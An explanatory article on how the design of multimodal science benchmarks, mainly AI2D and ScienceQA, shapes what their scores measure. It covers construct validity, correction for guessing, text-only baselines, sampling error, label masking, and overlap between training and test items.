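# How the design of AI2D, ScienceQA, MathVista, MMMU and related science benchmarks shapes what their scores measure

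## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

A science question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers give an AI model the questions and report the percentage it answers correctly. Many of the questions come with a picture, such as a food-web diagram, a line chart or a microscope photograph, so these benchmarks test models that accept images as well as text. The best known include AI2D, ScienceQA, MathVista, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Researchers often also test models on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two collections of very difficult questions written by subject experts.

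Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, trace these benchmarks back to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that researchers used to test whether a model could name the object in a picture. Tests with questions in ordinary language came next, followed by tests with exam-level material. Researchers built harder tests because the earlier ones had become saturated, meaning that nearly all current models answered the items correctly and the tests no longer separated them.

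An item is one question together with the material needed to ask and mark it. In a diagram benchmark, an item might consist of a drawing of a pond food web, the question "Which population would grow first if the frogs died out?", four options (crickets, herons, snakes, pondweed) and a reference answer, crickets, which the model does not see. The three wrong options are called distractors. A random guess would be right one time in four, so the item's chance rate is 25%. Software compares the model's choice with the reference answer and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The benchmark score, or accuracy, is the average of these marks, so a model with 720 matches on 900 items scores 80%.

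### Construct and validity

Few people care about those 900 items for their own sake. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People treat such a score as evidence of something general that nobody can observe directly, like reasoning ability. The measurement literature calls this a construct. For a science benchmark, the construct might be "understanding diagrams" or "college-level knowledge of chemistry". Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from the score.

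Validity therefore belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test, as the psychologist Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. The same score of 80% can be good support for "this model answers most school questions about food webs" and poor support for "this model can read a diagram". Under the demanding definition in the Stanford chapter, a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The chapter gives the cautionary example of a coding benchmark with very stable rankings whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The top models turn out to be those trained on that site. Their scores are reproducible but come from memorization, and adding more items from the same site would only measure that memorization more precisely.

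Messick named two ways a test can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. For example, a test of "scientific reasoning" that asks only for facts omits designing experiments and interpreting data. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than what the test is meant to measure affects the scores. This can lower scores, as when weak readers fail a test of subject knowledge because its prose is dense. A rigid answer format can have the same effect on an AI model. Scores can also rise because the wording gives the answer away or the test-taker has seen the material before.

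What counts as irrelevant depends on which construct the tester wants to measure, and Messick admitted that this is contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American maths teachers call mathematical power. Science diagrams raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model picks "crickets" without tracing any arrows in the drawing, because its training text contained plenty about what frogs eat. The answer is good evidence that the model knows some biology but no evidence that it can read diagrams.

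Benchmark designers could make clear what a score shows by defining what they mean to measure, but many do so only loosely. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions concerned contested notions. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

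Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, as their worked example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to a word problem, and the metric is an exact match with the reference. They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, but are doubtful when readers treat its "maths problems" as a test of "logical reasoning".

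### Guessing and partial knowledge

Luck is an irrelevant influence with a standard correction. Assume that a model either knows the answer to an item or picks at random among the options. Let $k$ be the share of items it knows and $g$ the chance rate. It gets all of the known items right, plus a fraction $g$ of the remaining $1-k$, so its accuracy $p$ is

$$p = k + (1-k)g.$$

Solving for the share known gives

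$$k = \frac{p-g}{1-g}.$$

A model that scores 70% on four-option items can therefore answer (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% of them without guessing, and got the other ten points by guessing. School examiners used the same correction long before AI. They divided the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options and subtracted the result from the number of right answers. On 100 items, that gives 70 − 30/3 = 60. Some current benchmarks apply the correction item by item because chance rates differ between items. In *MuseBench* (2026), which tests understanding of audiovisual art, they differ because the number of options varies. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, gives the example of a score of 0.5, which is above chance where guessing earns 0.25 but not where it earns 0.5.

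Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption behind the formula "usually totally implausible". Robert Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (1988) gives the example of an examinee who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one distractor on each. Guessing among the remaining three options yields, on average, five right and ten wrong. The corrected score is 1⅔, as if the examinee knew the answers to about 11% of the items, when they had only partial knowledge of each. Misinformation has the opposite effect, because someone who firmly believes in a distractor does worse than chance, and $k$ comes out too low or even negative.

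AI models do not guess at random on items they don't know. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, put each problem to the same model eight times and calculated how often two wrong answers to one problem agreed. On four-option items from GPQA, wrong answers by the open model Qwen3-8B agreed 77% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 65% with it off. Random picks among three distractors would agree about a third of the time. This alone does not invalidate the formula, because a model with a consistent but arbitrary preference on each unknown item would still pick the right option at roughly the chance rate over a large test. The formula becomes unreliable when the preferences lean towards the correct option or towards a distractor, and test writers design distractors to be tempting. It seems safest to treat $k$ as a rough way to compare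 tests with different chance rates, not as a count of known facts.

Other scoring rules can reveal partial knowledge. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 language models on multiple-choice questions under six rules from educational testing. Deducting points for wrong answers and letting models abstain produced nearly the same ranking as plain accuracy. The ranking changed more, and by more than rewording the prompt could explain, when models had to eliminate wrong options or keep answering until they were right. Under plain accuracy, a model that wavered between two options and a model that had no idea both score 1 if they pick correctly.

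### Scores without the image

The blind score is a model's accuracy when it receives only the text of the question and its options, without the image. It gives evidence of visual dependence, the degree to which answering an item requires its picture. In Brown, Yang and colleagues' *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of 847 multiple-choice items from MMMU without seeing any images. The researchers counted refusals as errors, so the model would probably have scored higher had it guessed every time.

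A high blind score can come from guessing, background knowledge or leaked cues. Guessing alone yields the chance rate. If every item had four options, the know-or-guess formula would reduce a blind score of 52.3% to about 36% after correcting for chance. Background knowledge can raise the score further. For example, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing the photograph because refrigerators are all about the same height. Leaked cues are regularities in the questions and answers themselves, and Brown and colleagues found them in two tests of spatial understanding. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involved them. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions had the answer "2".

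To tell leaked cues from background knowledge, Brown and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the split until they had tested every question. Training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, so the text of those benchmarks contains patterns that a model can learn. On MMMU, its score fell by 0.7 points when measured by the probability it gave to the right option, and rose by a still modest 5.4 points in plain accuracy. GPT-4o's success on MMMU without the images thus probably comes mostly from what it learned in ordinary training. That matters a great deal if the score is used to support a claim about reading images, but hardly at all if the claim is about college knowledge.

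A low blind score does not rule out text cues that the model has not yet learned to use. Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% blind on MMStar, whose designers selected items that need the image, and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores are close to chance, yet training on the text raised them by 5.4 and 13.6 points. Models can also learn such cues without seeing the test, from practice questions that follow the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its score rose by 20.4 points with vision and 18.8 without, so the gain with vision is not good evidence that the model's visual ability improved.

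### Sampling error

Even a test free of all these faults gives an imprecise number, because its items are a limited selection from the questions that could have been on it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on 900 items has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 900. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 77.4% to 82.6%. Halving its width takes four times as many items. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

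The standard error formula assumes that the items are independent. When several items share a passage or picture, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong, so the test provides less information than its item count suggests. When Miller recalculated the standard error to account for this on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Benchmarks that ask several questions about one diagram need the same adjustment.

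Sampling error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions like them. Estimates of benchmark accuracy are uncertain only because a model may answer differently from one run to the next, while estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions the test happens to include. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is inconclusive.

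### Ranking models and stating a level

People use benchmark scores to say which model is better and to say how much a model can do. Educational testers call the first use norm-referenced and the second criterion-referenced, and evidence that supports one often does not support the other.

A ranking depends on the differences between models on the same items. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 83% on 900 items. If the two results are treated as independent, the 3-point gap has a margin of about 3.6 points either way, so it could be noise. But models tend to find the same questions hard. If their item-by-item scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's paired method cuts the margin to about 2.5 points, and the lead becomes statistically significant. Frary pointed out that correcting for guessing doesn't affect such a comparison as long as both models answer every item and all the items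 have the same number of options. With mixed numbers of options, the correction can reorder models, because the penalty for a wrong answer is larger on an item with two options than on an item with ten. Leaked cues also do little harm to a ranking if they help every model equally, but they distort it when one developer has trained on similar questions and another has not.

A benchmark can rank models correctly without showing which ability the better models have more of. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with each other. In a subset of benchmarks that varied in answer format, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. Desai and colleagues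 note that a single general ability could be driving performance on all the tests, in which case the labels might be accurate and the abilities correlated. Correlations between rankings aren't enough to establish whether this is the case. Either way, a lead on a benchmark labelled "reasoning" is weak evidence of a lead in reasoning specifically.

A score can show how much a test-taker knows only if the items are linked to a defined body of material. Frary's example is a list of 1,000 spelling words. A pupil who correctly spells 85 of 100 words dictated at random from the list can probably spell about 850 of the whole list. The score would be higher on a multiple-choice version, partly because of lucky guesses and partly because recognising the right spelling is easier than producing it. No formula predicts the increase, so the tester has to run both versions to measure it. Science benchmarks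 rarely have anything like this list. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items only from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Scoring 80% on such a collection does not mean knowing 80% of school science or of any other defined body of material, which is presumably why Miller writes that a lone score usually has no inherent meaning.

A human baseline, the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions, gives a model's score a point of comparison, and 32.4% of the reviewed benchmarks had one. Saturation makes a benchmark less useful for ranking models, but not necessarily for measuring what they can do. Desai and colleagues had to drop four benchmarks from their comparison because the best model scored barely above the median model, which makes a ranking pointless. If the scores on such a test are near 100% and the items resist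 guessing and leaked cues, it remains decent evidence that today's models can answer questions of that kind.

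## AI2D: school science diagrams with crowd-written questions

Current models have largely saturated AI2D (AI2 Diagrams). Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and the University of Washington released it in 2016 to test whether software could recover the structure of a school science diagram and reason about it. The dataset contains thousands of diagrams with detailed annotations of the arrows and labels, plus multiple-choice questions. Most people now use only the questions and report a single accuracy figure.

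### Collecting the diagrams and questions

*A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images* (Kembhavi, Salvato and colleagues, 2016) focused on diagrams because computer vision research had concentrated on photographs. A food web shows who eats whom across many species, which is hard to capture in one photo. Arrows in diagrams also need interpreting, since they usually stand for eating in a food chain, a change of phase in a water cycle and rotation in a drawing of planets.

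The researchers scraped AI2D's diagrams from Google Image Search, using search terms based on chapter titles in science textbooks for grades 1 to 6. The diagrams therefore cover textbook topics but need not come from textbooks, although the documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, says that they do. In *Introducing the diagrammatic mode*, Hiippala and Bateman (2020) point out that the people who drew them ranged from students to professional designers, and that scraping separated the drawings from their original context. A diagram that originally relied on nearby text for explanation therefore appears in AI2D without it.

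Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, then annotated the images in six phases:

1. They marked four kinds of element: illustrations, text boxes, arrows and arrowheads.
2. They sorted the text boxes by whether each one related to the whole picture, to a single element, or to a link within or between objects.
3. They sorted the arrows by whether each one connected parts of one object, connected different objects, or did neither.
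4. They picked the origin and destination of each linking arrow.
5. They matched the remaining labels and descriptions to the elements they referred to.
6. They wrote multiple-choice questions about each diagram, with answers, in the style of grade-school science.

The workers marked more than 118,000 elements and 53,000 relationships and wrote more than 15,000 questions, each with four options. Kembhavi and colleagues do not describe checking whether each question needed its diagram or having a second person confirm the answer.

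### The diagram parse graph

The annotations of each image form a diagram parse graph. Its nodes (points) represent the elements of the diagram, and its edges (lines joining the points) represent relationships of ten types.

One food web in AI2D has an arrow linking a tree and a mule deer. In a graph of such a diagram, the two drawings, their printed names, the arrow and the arrowhead are all nodes. An "intra-object label" edge connects each name to its drawing, an "arrow head assignment" edge connects the arrowhead to the rest of the arrow, and an "inter-object linkage" edge connects the tree to the deer.

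The graph records that the tree and the deer are linked, but not that the deer eats the tree. Kembhavi and colleagues divided the problem into syntactic parsing, which recovers the graph from the image, and semantic interpretation, which works out what the graph means. They used the questions to test semantic interpretation. To answer the question about this food web, a model has to find the link between tree and deer, interpret it as eating, and infer how eating affects the two populations.

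### How many diagrams, and which ones are the test

Published counts for AI2D differ. The 2016 paper gives more than 5,000 diagrams, with 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Later descriptions, including the project's web page, Allen Institute for AI's *Diagram Understanding*, give 4,903, while the Registry of Open Data on AWS's *AI2 Diagram Dataset (AI2D)* lists 4,817. The project page also gives the number of questions as 4,563, far fewer than 15,000. My best guess is that 4,563 is the number of diagrams that have questions, but the page doesn't explain the figure.

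The question total is easier to reconcile. In *From Terminology to Diagrams*, Ortega and Gómez-Pérez (2026) trained models on 12,403 AI2D questions, and Hugging Face's *ai2d*, a widely used test file, has 3,088. The sum, 15,491, fits "more than 15,000". If the test questions still cover about 1,000 diagrams, there are about three per diagram, so Miller's adjustment for items that share material applies.

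AI2D also has no validation set, meaning questions set aside to check progress during training so that developers can leave the test untouched. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), which introduces the Allen Institute's Molmo family of open models, describes making one by holding back 384 images.

### The 2016 results

Kembhavi and colleagues scored parsing by comparing the set $A$ of nodes and edges that a program proposed with the set $B$ in the crowd's graph:

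$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the two sets have ten members each and share eight, the score is 8/12, or 67%. The researchers' parser, DSDP-Net, went through thousands of candidate relationships one at a time and decided whether to add each to the graph. It averaged 51.45%, compared with 41.02% and 28.96% for two simpler search methods.

For the questions, the comparison was with a standard visual question answering (VQA) model of the time, which squeezed the whole image into a short list of numbers and matched it against each option. The researchers' alternative, DQA-Net, used the parse graph. It combined the question with each option $k$ to form a statement and turned that statement into a list of numbers $s_k$. It did the same for every relationship in the graph, giving $m_1, m_2$ and so on. An option's score was its similarity to the best-matching relationship,

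$$\gamma_k = \max_i \, s_k^{\top} m_i,$$

and the model chose the option with the highest score.

The VQA model answered 29.06% of AI2D questions correctly after training on questions about ordinary images and 32.90% after training on AI2D. DQA-Net got 38.47%. Since the chance rate is 25%, these scores correspond under the know-or-guess formula to answering about 5%, 11% and 18% of questions without guessing.

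Kembhavi and colleagues took DQA-Net's lead as evidence that parse graphs capture the meaning that the questions require. But DQA-Net received the diagram's contents as a list of facts, whereas the VQA model received only a compressed representation of the image. Access to the printed words alone, without any information from the arrows, might have produced much of the lead.

The paper reports no text-only score, so we can't tell how much of the 38.47% came from the diagrams. The VQA model's improvement after training on AI2D may also come from leaked cues rather than the diagrams. Today's models know far more science than those of 2016, and five of them averaged 66.7% without the images in the *MMGist* audit (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

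AI2D also has no human score to compare models against. If most ten-year-olds would get 95%, then 38% was a very poor result. But if vague questions and wrong reference answers would limit careful adults to 85%, a model that scores 90% has partly learned to reproduce the crowd's mistakes.

### What the crowd's graphs left out

For *AI2D-RST* (Hiippala, Alikhani and colleagues, 2019), five students of English annotated 1,000 of the diagrams again. These "experts" had about ten hours of initial training, a written guide and regular feedback. They recorded which elements belong together visually, how the diagram is laid out, which elements the arrows and lines connect, and how each part contributes to the diagram's message.

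The crowd's graphs could not represent groups. In one food web, an arrow runs between the printed words "Gray wolf" and a drawing of a hare. The crowd's scheme connects the words to the hare and leaves out the drawing of the wolf. The new scheme first groups the wolf's name with its picture and then attaches the arrow to the group.

The graphs also leave out larger structures, because the ten relationship types mostly describe neighbouring elements, such as a label and the thing it names. For example, the graph for a diagram of the phases of the moon splits into disconnected pieces because no relationship type covers how one labelled phase relates to the next.

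Hiippala and Bateman traced a similar failure to the first annotation phase. A diagram of the rock cycle shows a cross-section of the ground with labels such as "Magma" placed on its regions. Workers outlined the whole cross-section as a single shape, so the graph had no nodes for the magma or any layer of rock to connect the labels to, and it contained no cycle. The diagram's arrows also skip two of the steps, which a viewer has to fill in from knowledge of geology.

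Another complaint is that the crowd's graphs mix arrows visible in the drawing with relationships that a reader infers. Hiippala (2019), in *Classifying Diagrams and Their Parts using Graph Neural Networks*, trained the same kinds of neural network on the crowd's graphs and on expert graphs that separate the two, to test whether the separation helped. The expert graphs were better for recognising a diagram's type, such as a cycle or a cross-section. For recognising individual elements, the best network reached 93% accuracy on the crowd's graphs and 88% on the expert ones, though the two sets do not contain quite the same types of element.

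The student annotators agreed well, with kappa values from 0.73 for the message structure to 0.88 for connections. They agreed much less on rare relationships such as cause and effect. They had helped develop the guide they were following, so outsiders might agree less.

These gaps matter for the 2016 parsing scores, because a program that recovered the rock cycle correctly would have lost marks for differing from the crowd's annotations. They matter much less for the accuracy figures people quote today, which depend only on the questions and answers. Hiippala and colleagues did not re-annotate those.

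### From two tasks to one number

Some early question-answering systems took parse graphs as input. Ortega and Gómez-Pérez list two that scored about 33% on the diagram questions in TQA, a related benchmark of textbook questions. General models that accept images directly made the graphs unnecessary. The Hugging Face test file contains the question, options, answer and image, but no graphs.

AI2D's training questions make up 1.3% of the examples in Molmo's final training stage, and MathVista, a later benchmark for mathematics with images, reuses some AI2D items. EvalScope prompts models to reason step by step on AI2D and scores them by multiple-choice accuracy.

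People no longer agree on what AI2D accuracy measures. EvalScope's documentation describes the task as diagram understanding and visual reasoning. Yuan and colleagues file it under "Diagram & OCR", next to a test of reading printed text in images. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI2D_TEST*, an entry in a database of model answers, is tagged "science" and "knowledge". Kembhavi and colleagues could compare a parsing score with a question score, but a single accuracy figure does not allow that comparison.

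### Letters in place of labels

In some AI2D questions, the answer options are letters that mark the labelled parts of the diagram, and the model has to give the letter of the correct part. Researchers draw these letters either in opaque boxes, which hide the original text, or in transparent boxes, which leave it legible under the letter.

A question might ask which letter marks the nucleus in a drawing of a cell with parts lettered A to F. With transparent boxes, the word "nucleus" is still visible under the C, so the model can find the word and report the letter printed over it, which mainly tests reading. With opaque boxes, the model has to recognize the nucleus by its appearance or position. If opaque boxes cover the names in a food web, a model must identify the animals from the drawings before it can use the arrows.

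Covering the text with opaque boxes may also make some items unfair. If a diagram is mostly words joined by arrows, the boxes hide what a person would use to answer. Human scores on both versions would show how often this happens, but the 2016 paper reports none.

The Molmo team found that published results mix the two versions. It lists the evaluations of Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini as using opaque boxes, and those of PaliGemma and Cambrian-1 as using transparent ones. It trained Molmo on both and used transparent boxes for its main results, but also published the opaque scores. Ortega and Gómez-Pérez say the opaque version is more common and report both scores for several other models.

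| Model | Opaque boxes (%) | Transparent boxes (%) | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoE-1B | 75.7 | 86.4 | 10.7 | *Molmo and PixMo* |
| Molmo-7B-O | 79.8 | 90.7 | 10.9 | *Molmo and PixMo* |
| Molmo-7B-D | 82.4 | 93.2 | 10.8 | *Molmo and PixMo* |
| Molmo-72B | 86.4 | 96.3 | 9.9 | *Molmo and PixMo* |
| LLaVA OneVision 7B | 79.5 | 89.9 | 10.4 | Ortega and Gómez-Pérez |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 80.6 | 83.0 | 2.4 | Ortega and Gómez-Pérez |
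| Pixtral 12B | 76.5 | 79.0 | 2.5 | Ortega and Gómez-Pérez |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.0 | 83.5 | 10.5 | Ortega and Gómez-Pérez |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 94.2 | 19.6 | Ortega and Gómez-Pérez |

The Molmo rows are the clearest evidence because one team tested the same models on both versions. Hiding the text lowered each model's score by about 10 or 11 points. Molmo-72B's error rate nearly quadrupled, from 3.7% to 13.6%.

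The gaps in the other rows, which range from 2.4 to 19.6 points, are harder to interpret. Ortega and Gómez-Pérez copied some scores from earlier papers and measured others themselves. For Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemini and GPT-4o, they give the opaque scores to two decimals, but the transparent scores appear to be rounded to one. That suggests two sets of test runs, possibly with different prompts, so the boxes may not account for all of each gap. I would not conclude from these rows that GPT-4o depends on printed labels eight times as much as Qwen2-VL.

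Mixing scores from the two versions can still reverse a ranking. GPT-4o scores below Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA OneVision on the version with opaque boxes and above all three on the version with transparent boxes. A table that compares two models using scores from different versions can put the weaker model 10 points ahead.

### Current scores

In January 2026, several open models scored between 92% and 94.5% on the version with legible labels, according to Wizwand's leaderboard of published results, *Multimodal Understanding on AI2D no mask*. Innovator-VL led with 94.46%, followed by LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 with 93.91% and MiniCPM-V 4.5 with 93.88%. With about 3,000 questions, half-point gaps between neighbouring models are within the noise. The Stanford database, which holds 254 models' answers to the 3,088 test questions, lists the benchmark as saturated.

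Models have more room to improve when the labels are hidden. In April 2026, BAGEL led the companion leaderboard, Wizwand's *Diagram Understanding on AI2D w mask (Score)*, with 88.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.6%, and the lowest-scoring entry got 43.2%.

Small leads on this version also call for caution. Ortega and Gómez-Pérez report a new state of the art with their 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 83.45% against 82.40% for the Molmo model of the same size. That 1.05-point lead could be noise, since even Miller's paired method gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points on 3,088 questions if the models' item scores correlate at 0.5. The larger Molmo-72B had already scored 86.4% in 2024.

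Training on similar questions also raises scores. Ortega and Gómez-Pérez trained a model in stages, and the last stage raised its score with opaque boxes from 74.61% to 80.21%. That stage used 47,506 questions from existing benchmarks, including the 12,403 in AI2D's training set. Some of the gain may come from cues in the crowd workers' wording rather than better diagram reading. Molmo and LLaVA OneVision were also trained on AI2D questions, so the same doubt applies to their scores.

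## ScienceQA: school exercises, half of them without an image

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a collection of 21,208 multiple-choice school exercises, most of which come with a written explanation of the answer. Unlike AI2D, ScienceQA has a published test of how models do without the images and a human score to compare them with, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. Since 51.3% of the items have no image, a score on the whole benchmark only partly measures picture reading.

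### Exercises from a practice website

The questions come from IXL Learning, an online practice platform for American schools. Lu and colleagues downloaded the problems and used simple rules to split each one into question, hint, image, options, answer, lecture and solution. They deleted duplicates and problems with faulty data or only one option. Where several options were correct, they kept only one correct option. They shuffled the options so that the position of the right answer follows no pattern.

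The exercises align with California's school standards, and each is labeled with one of 379 skills, such as "Identify countries of Africa". ScienceQA is therefore closer than AI2D to testing a defined body of material, like Frary's list of spelling words. But the number of items per skill depends on what IXL had available, so a score of 80% on ScienceQA doesn't mean mastery of 80% of the curriculum.

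ScienceQA uses a broad definition of science that includes natural science, social science and "language science", where one task is to pick out the sentence that contains a metaphor. One social science item asks what a boy gives up by baking blueberry muffins instead of cranberry ones. About 82% of the items come from grades 3 to 8 and just under 10% from grades 9 to 12. Lu and colleagues describe the high-school items as close to the difficulty of US college admission tests, but they can change the overall score by ten points at most.

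In ScienceQA, 10,332 items (48.7%) have an image. Roughly 7,400 of these images are diagrams, including maps and charts, and 3,000 are natural images. Another 7,188 items have neither an image nor supporting text, only a question and its options.

### The chance rate and the human score

More than half of the items offer just two options, which makes guessing unusually profitable. The chance rate follows from the option counts:

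| Options | Items | Share of items (%) | Chance of a lucky guess (%) | Contribution to the chance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,045 | 52.08 | 50.0 | 26.04 |
| 3 | 5,078 | 23.94 | 33.3 | 7.98 |
| 4 | 4,893 | 23.07 | 25.0 | 5.77 |
| 5 | 192 | 0.91 | 20.0 | 0.18 |
| All | 21,208 | 100 | | 39.97 |

Lu and colleagues averaged three rounds of random guessing on the test items and got 39.83%, which agrees with the calculation to within sampling noise.

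The best model in the ScienceQA paper was GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only language model, which scored 75.17% after seeing two worked examples. Crowd workers scored 88.40%. Under the know-or-guess formula, GPT-3 could answer about 59% of the items without guessing and the workers about 81%, so the correction widens the gap from 13 points to 22.

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and had at least a high-school education. Each answered ten test items mixed with five screening items, and Lu and colleagues kept only those who got at least four of the five right. Someone guessing at random would pass that screen about 9% of the time. Lu and colleagues set the pay at $6 an hour, assuming 20 seconds per question. The human baseline therefore describes screened adults working quickly, and a pupil who had just finished the lesson might do better. The workers scored lower on grades 7 to 12 (82.42%)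 than on grades 1 to 6 (91.59%), as one would expect if they had forgotten some of their schooling.

### What the blind study can show

To test whether the items need all their parts, Lu and colleagues trained an older image-question model, Top-Down, with parts of the input missing.

| What the model received | All test items (%) | Items with an image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 39.85 | 35.15 |
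| Image only | 39.87 | 36.09 |
| Question and options | 54.44 | 50.37 |
| Question, options and text context | 56.61 | 52.80 |
| Question, options and image | 58.26 | 54.49 |
| Everything | 59.02 | 54.88 |

The ScienceQA paper notes that the question-only and image-only models score close to chance, and concludes that the dataset is "robust and reliable in distribution". This doesn't follow, because a model that receives only the question cannot read the options and can only pick a position, such as "the second one". Since the options were shuffled, their positions give no information about the answer. The expected score is therefore the chance rate, about 40%, no matter how much science the model knows or how many clues the question contains.

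These two rows also let us check the published chance rates, because a model that cannot see the options should score at chance within every group of items. Lu and colleagues give 46.13% for social science and 29.25% for language, but the two option-blind models scored 27–29% on social science and 45–47% on language, so the published figures are probably swapped. For items with an image, the published chance rate is 40.08%, but the option-blind models' scores suggest about 36%.

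A weak model given only the question and answer options, with no image or text context, still reached 54.44%. That is partly to be expected, since a third of the items contain nothing else. But the same model scored 50.37% on the items that do have an image, well above chance. Giving Top-Down the image as well as all the text added only 2.08 points on those items. The images may matter little, or Top-Down may have been bad at using them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

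GPT-3 is a better probe because it has far more knowledge. Instead of each image, it received a caption of at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), written by another program. The caption for a chart of monthly rainfall in Christchurch was "A series of photographs showing a variety of colorful objects". A map with one ocean highlighted was captioned as a painting of a penguin. GPT-3 got both items wrong, yet it scored 67.43% on items with an image. Depending on which chance rate is right, it could answer 46% to 49% of them without guessing. Some captions must have helped, but Lu and colleagues concede that the captions usually fail on diagrams, which make up most of the images.

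One of the items it got right shows how this happens. The question is which animal's neck is adapted for hunting in the same way as a stork's, and the options are a northern pintail and a black-headed heron. The text describes how the stork catches fish, and the picture shows a stork standing in grass. Answering requires knowing that herons hunt fish and that pintails, which are ducks, don't.

GPT-4 did better still as a text-only model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the image model LLaVA, reports a GPT-4 score of 82.69% overall and 70.75% on items with an image. As with GPT-4o on MMMU, refusals lowered the score, because GPT-4 often responded that an image or plot was missing.

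For *M3CoT* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024), three experts read the question, options, answer and explanation with the image hidden, and judged whether the text was enough to work out the reasoning. By majority vote, they removed at least 30% of the items with images. Seeing the explanation may have made some items look easier to solve from text than they are.

The images still carry useful information. *MM-BigBench* (2023) compared the text-only model Flan-T5-XXL with two image models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which beat it on ScienceQA by 6.7 and 5.9 points. Removing the text context lowered the image models' scores by 4.46 and 5.01 points, so the images helped only slightly more than the text context did.

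### A random split of similar exercises

Lu and colleagues randomly divided the items into 12,726 for training, 4,241 for validation and 4,241 for testing. This is standard practice, but *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) warns that shuffling a dataset leaks information when its items resemble each other. ScienceQA's items resemble each other a lot. The 379 skills have 56 items each on average, so a typical test item shares its skill with about 34 training items.

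Only 9,122 of the 21,208 questions are different. The rest repeat a wording with other options, another image or another text, as in "Will these magnets attract or repel each other?" under a new drawing. These counts allow a lower bound on the overlap. If a wording occurs $m$ times, a test item that uses it has $m-1$ twins, and the chance that none of them landed in the training set is about $0.4^{m-1}$. Summing over the different wordings $j$, the expected share of test items with a wording absent from training is

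$$\frac{1}{21{,}208}\sum_{j} m_j \, 0.4^{\,m_j-1} \;\le\; \frac{9{,}122}{21{,}208} = 43\%,$$

because $m \cdot 0.4^{m-1}$ is never more than 1. At least 57% of test items should therefore share their wording with a training item. The same argument applies to the pictures. The 10,332 items with an image use only 7,803 different images, so about a quarter or more of the test items that have one should show a picture that also appears in training.

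Shared wording reveals a lot about the answer when the fact stays the same and only the distractors change. In the magnet questions, a model still has to see which poles face each other, but it gets to practise the exact reasoning that the test requires. Chen and colleagues found a significant number of even closer matches, with identical questions and nearly identical images (more than 99% similar in greyscale), and removed them from their own benchmark.

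Nobody appears to have measured how much this overlap inflates ScienceQA scores. For comparison, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) reports a manual check of 1,000 test questions from each of three text-only datasets. The training set contained a paraphrase with the same answer for 27.5% to 33.6% of these questions, depending on the dataset.

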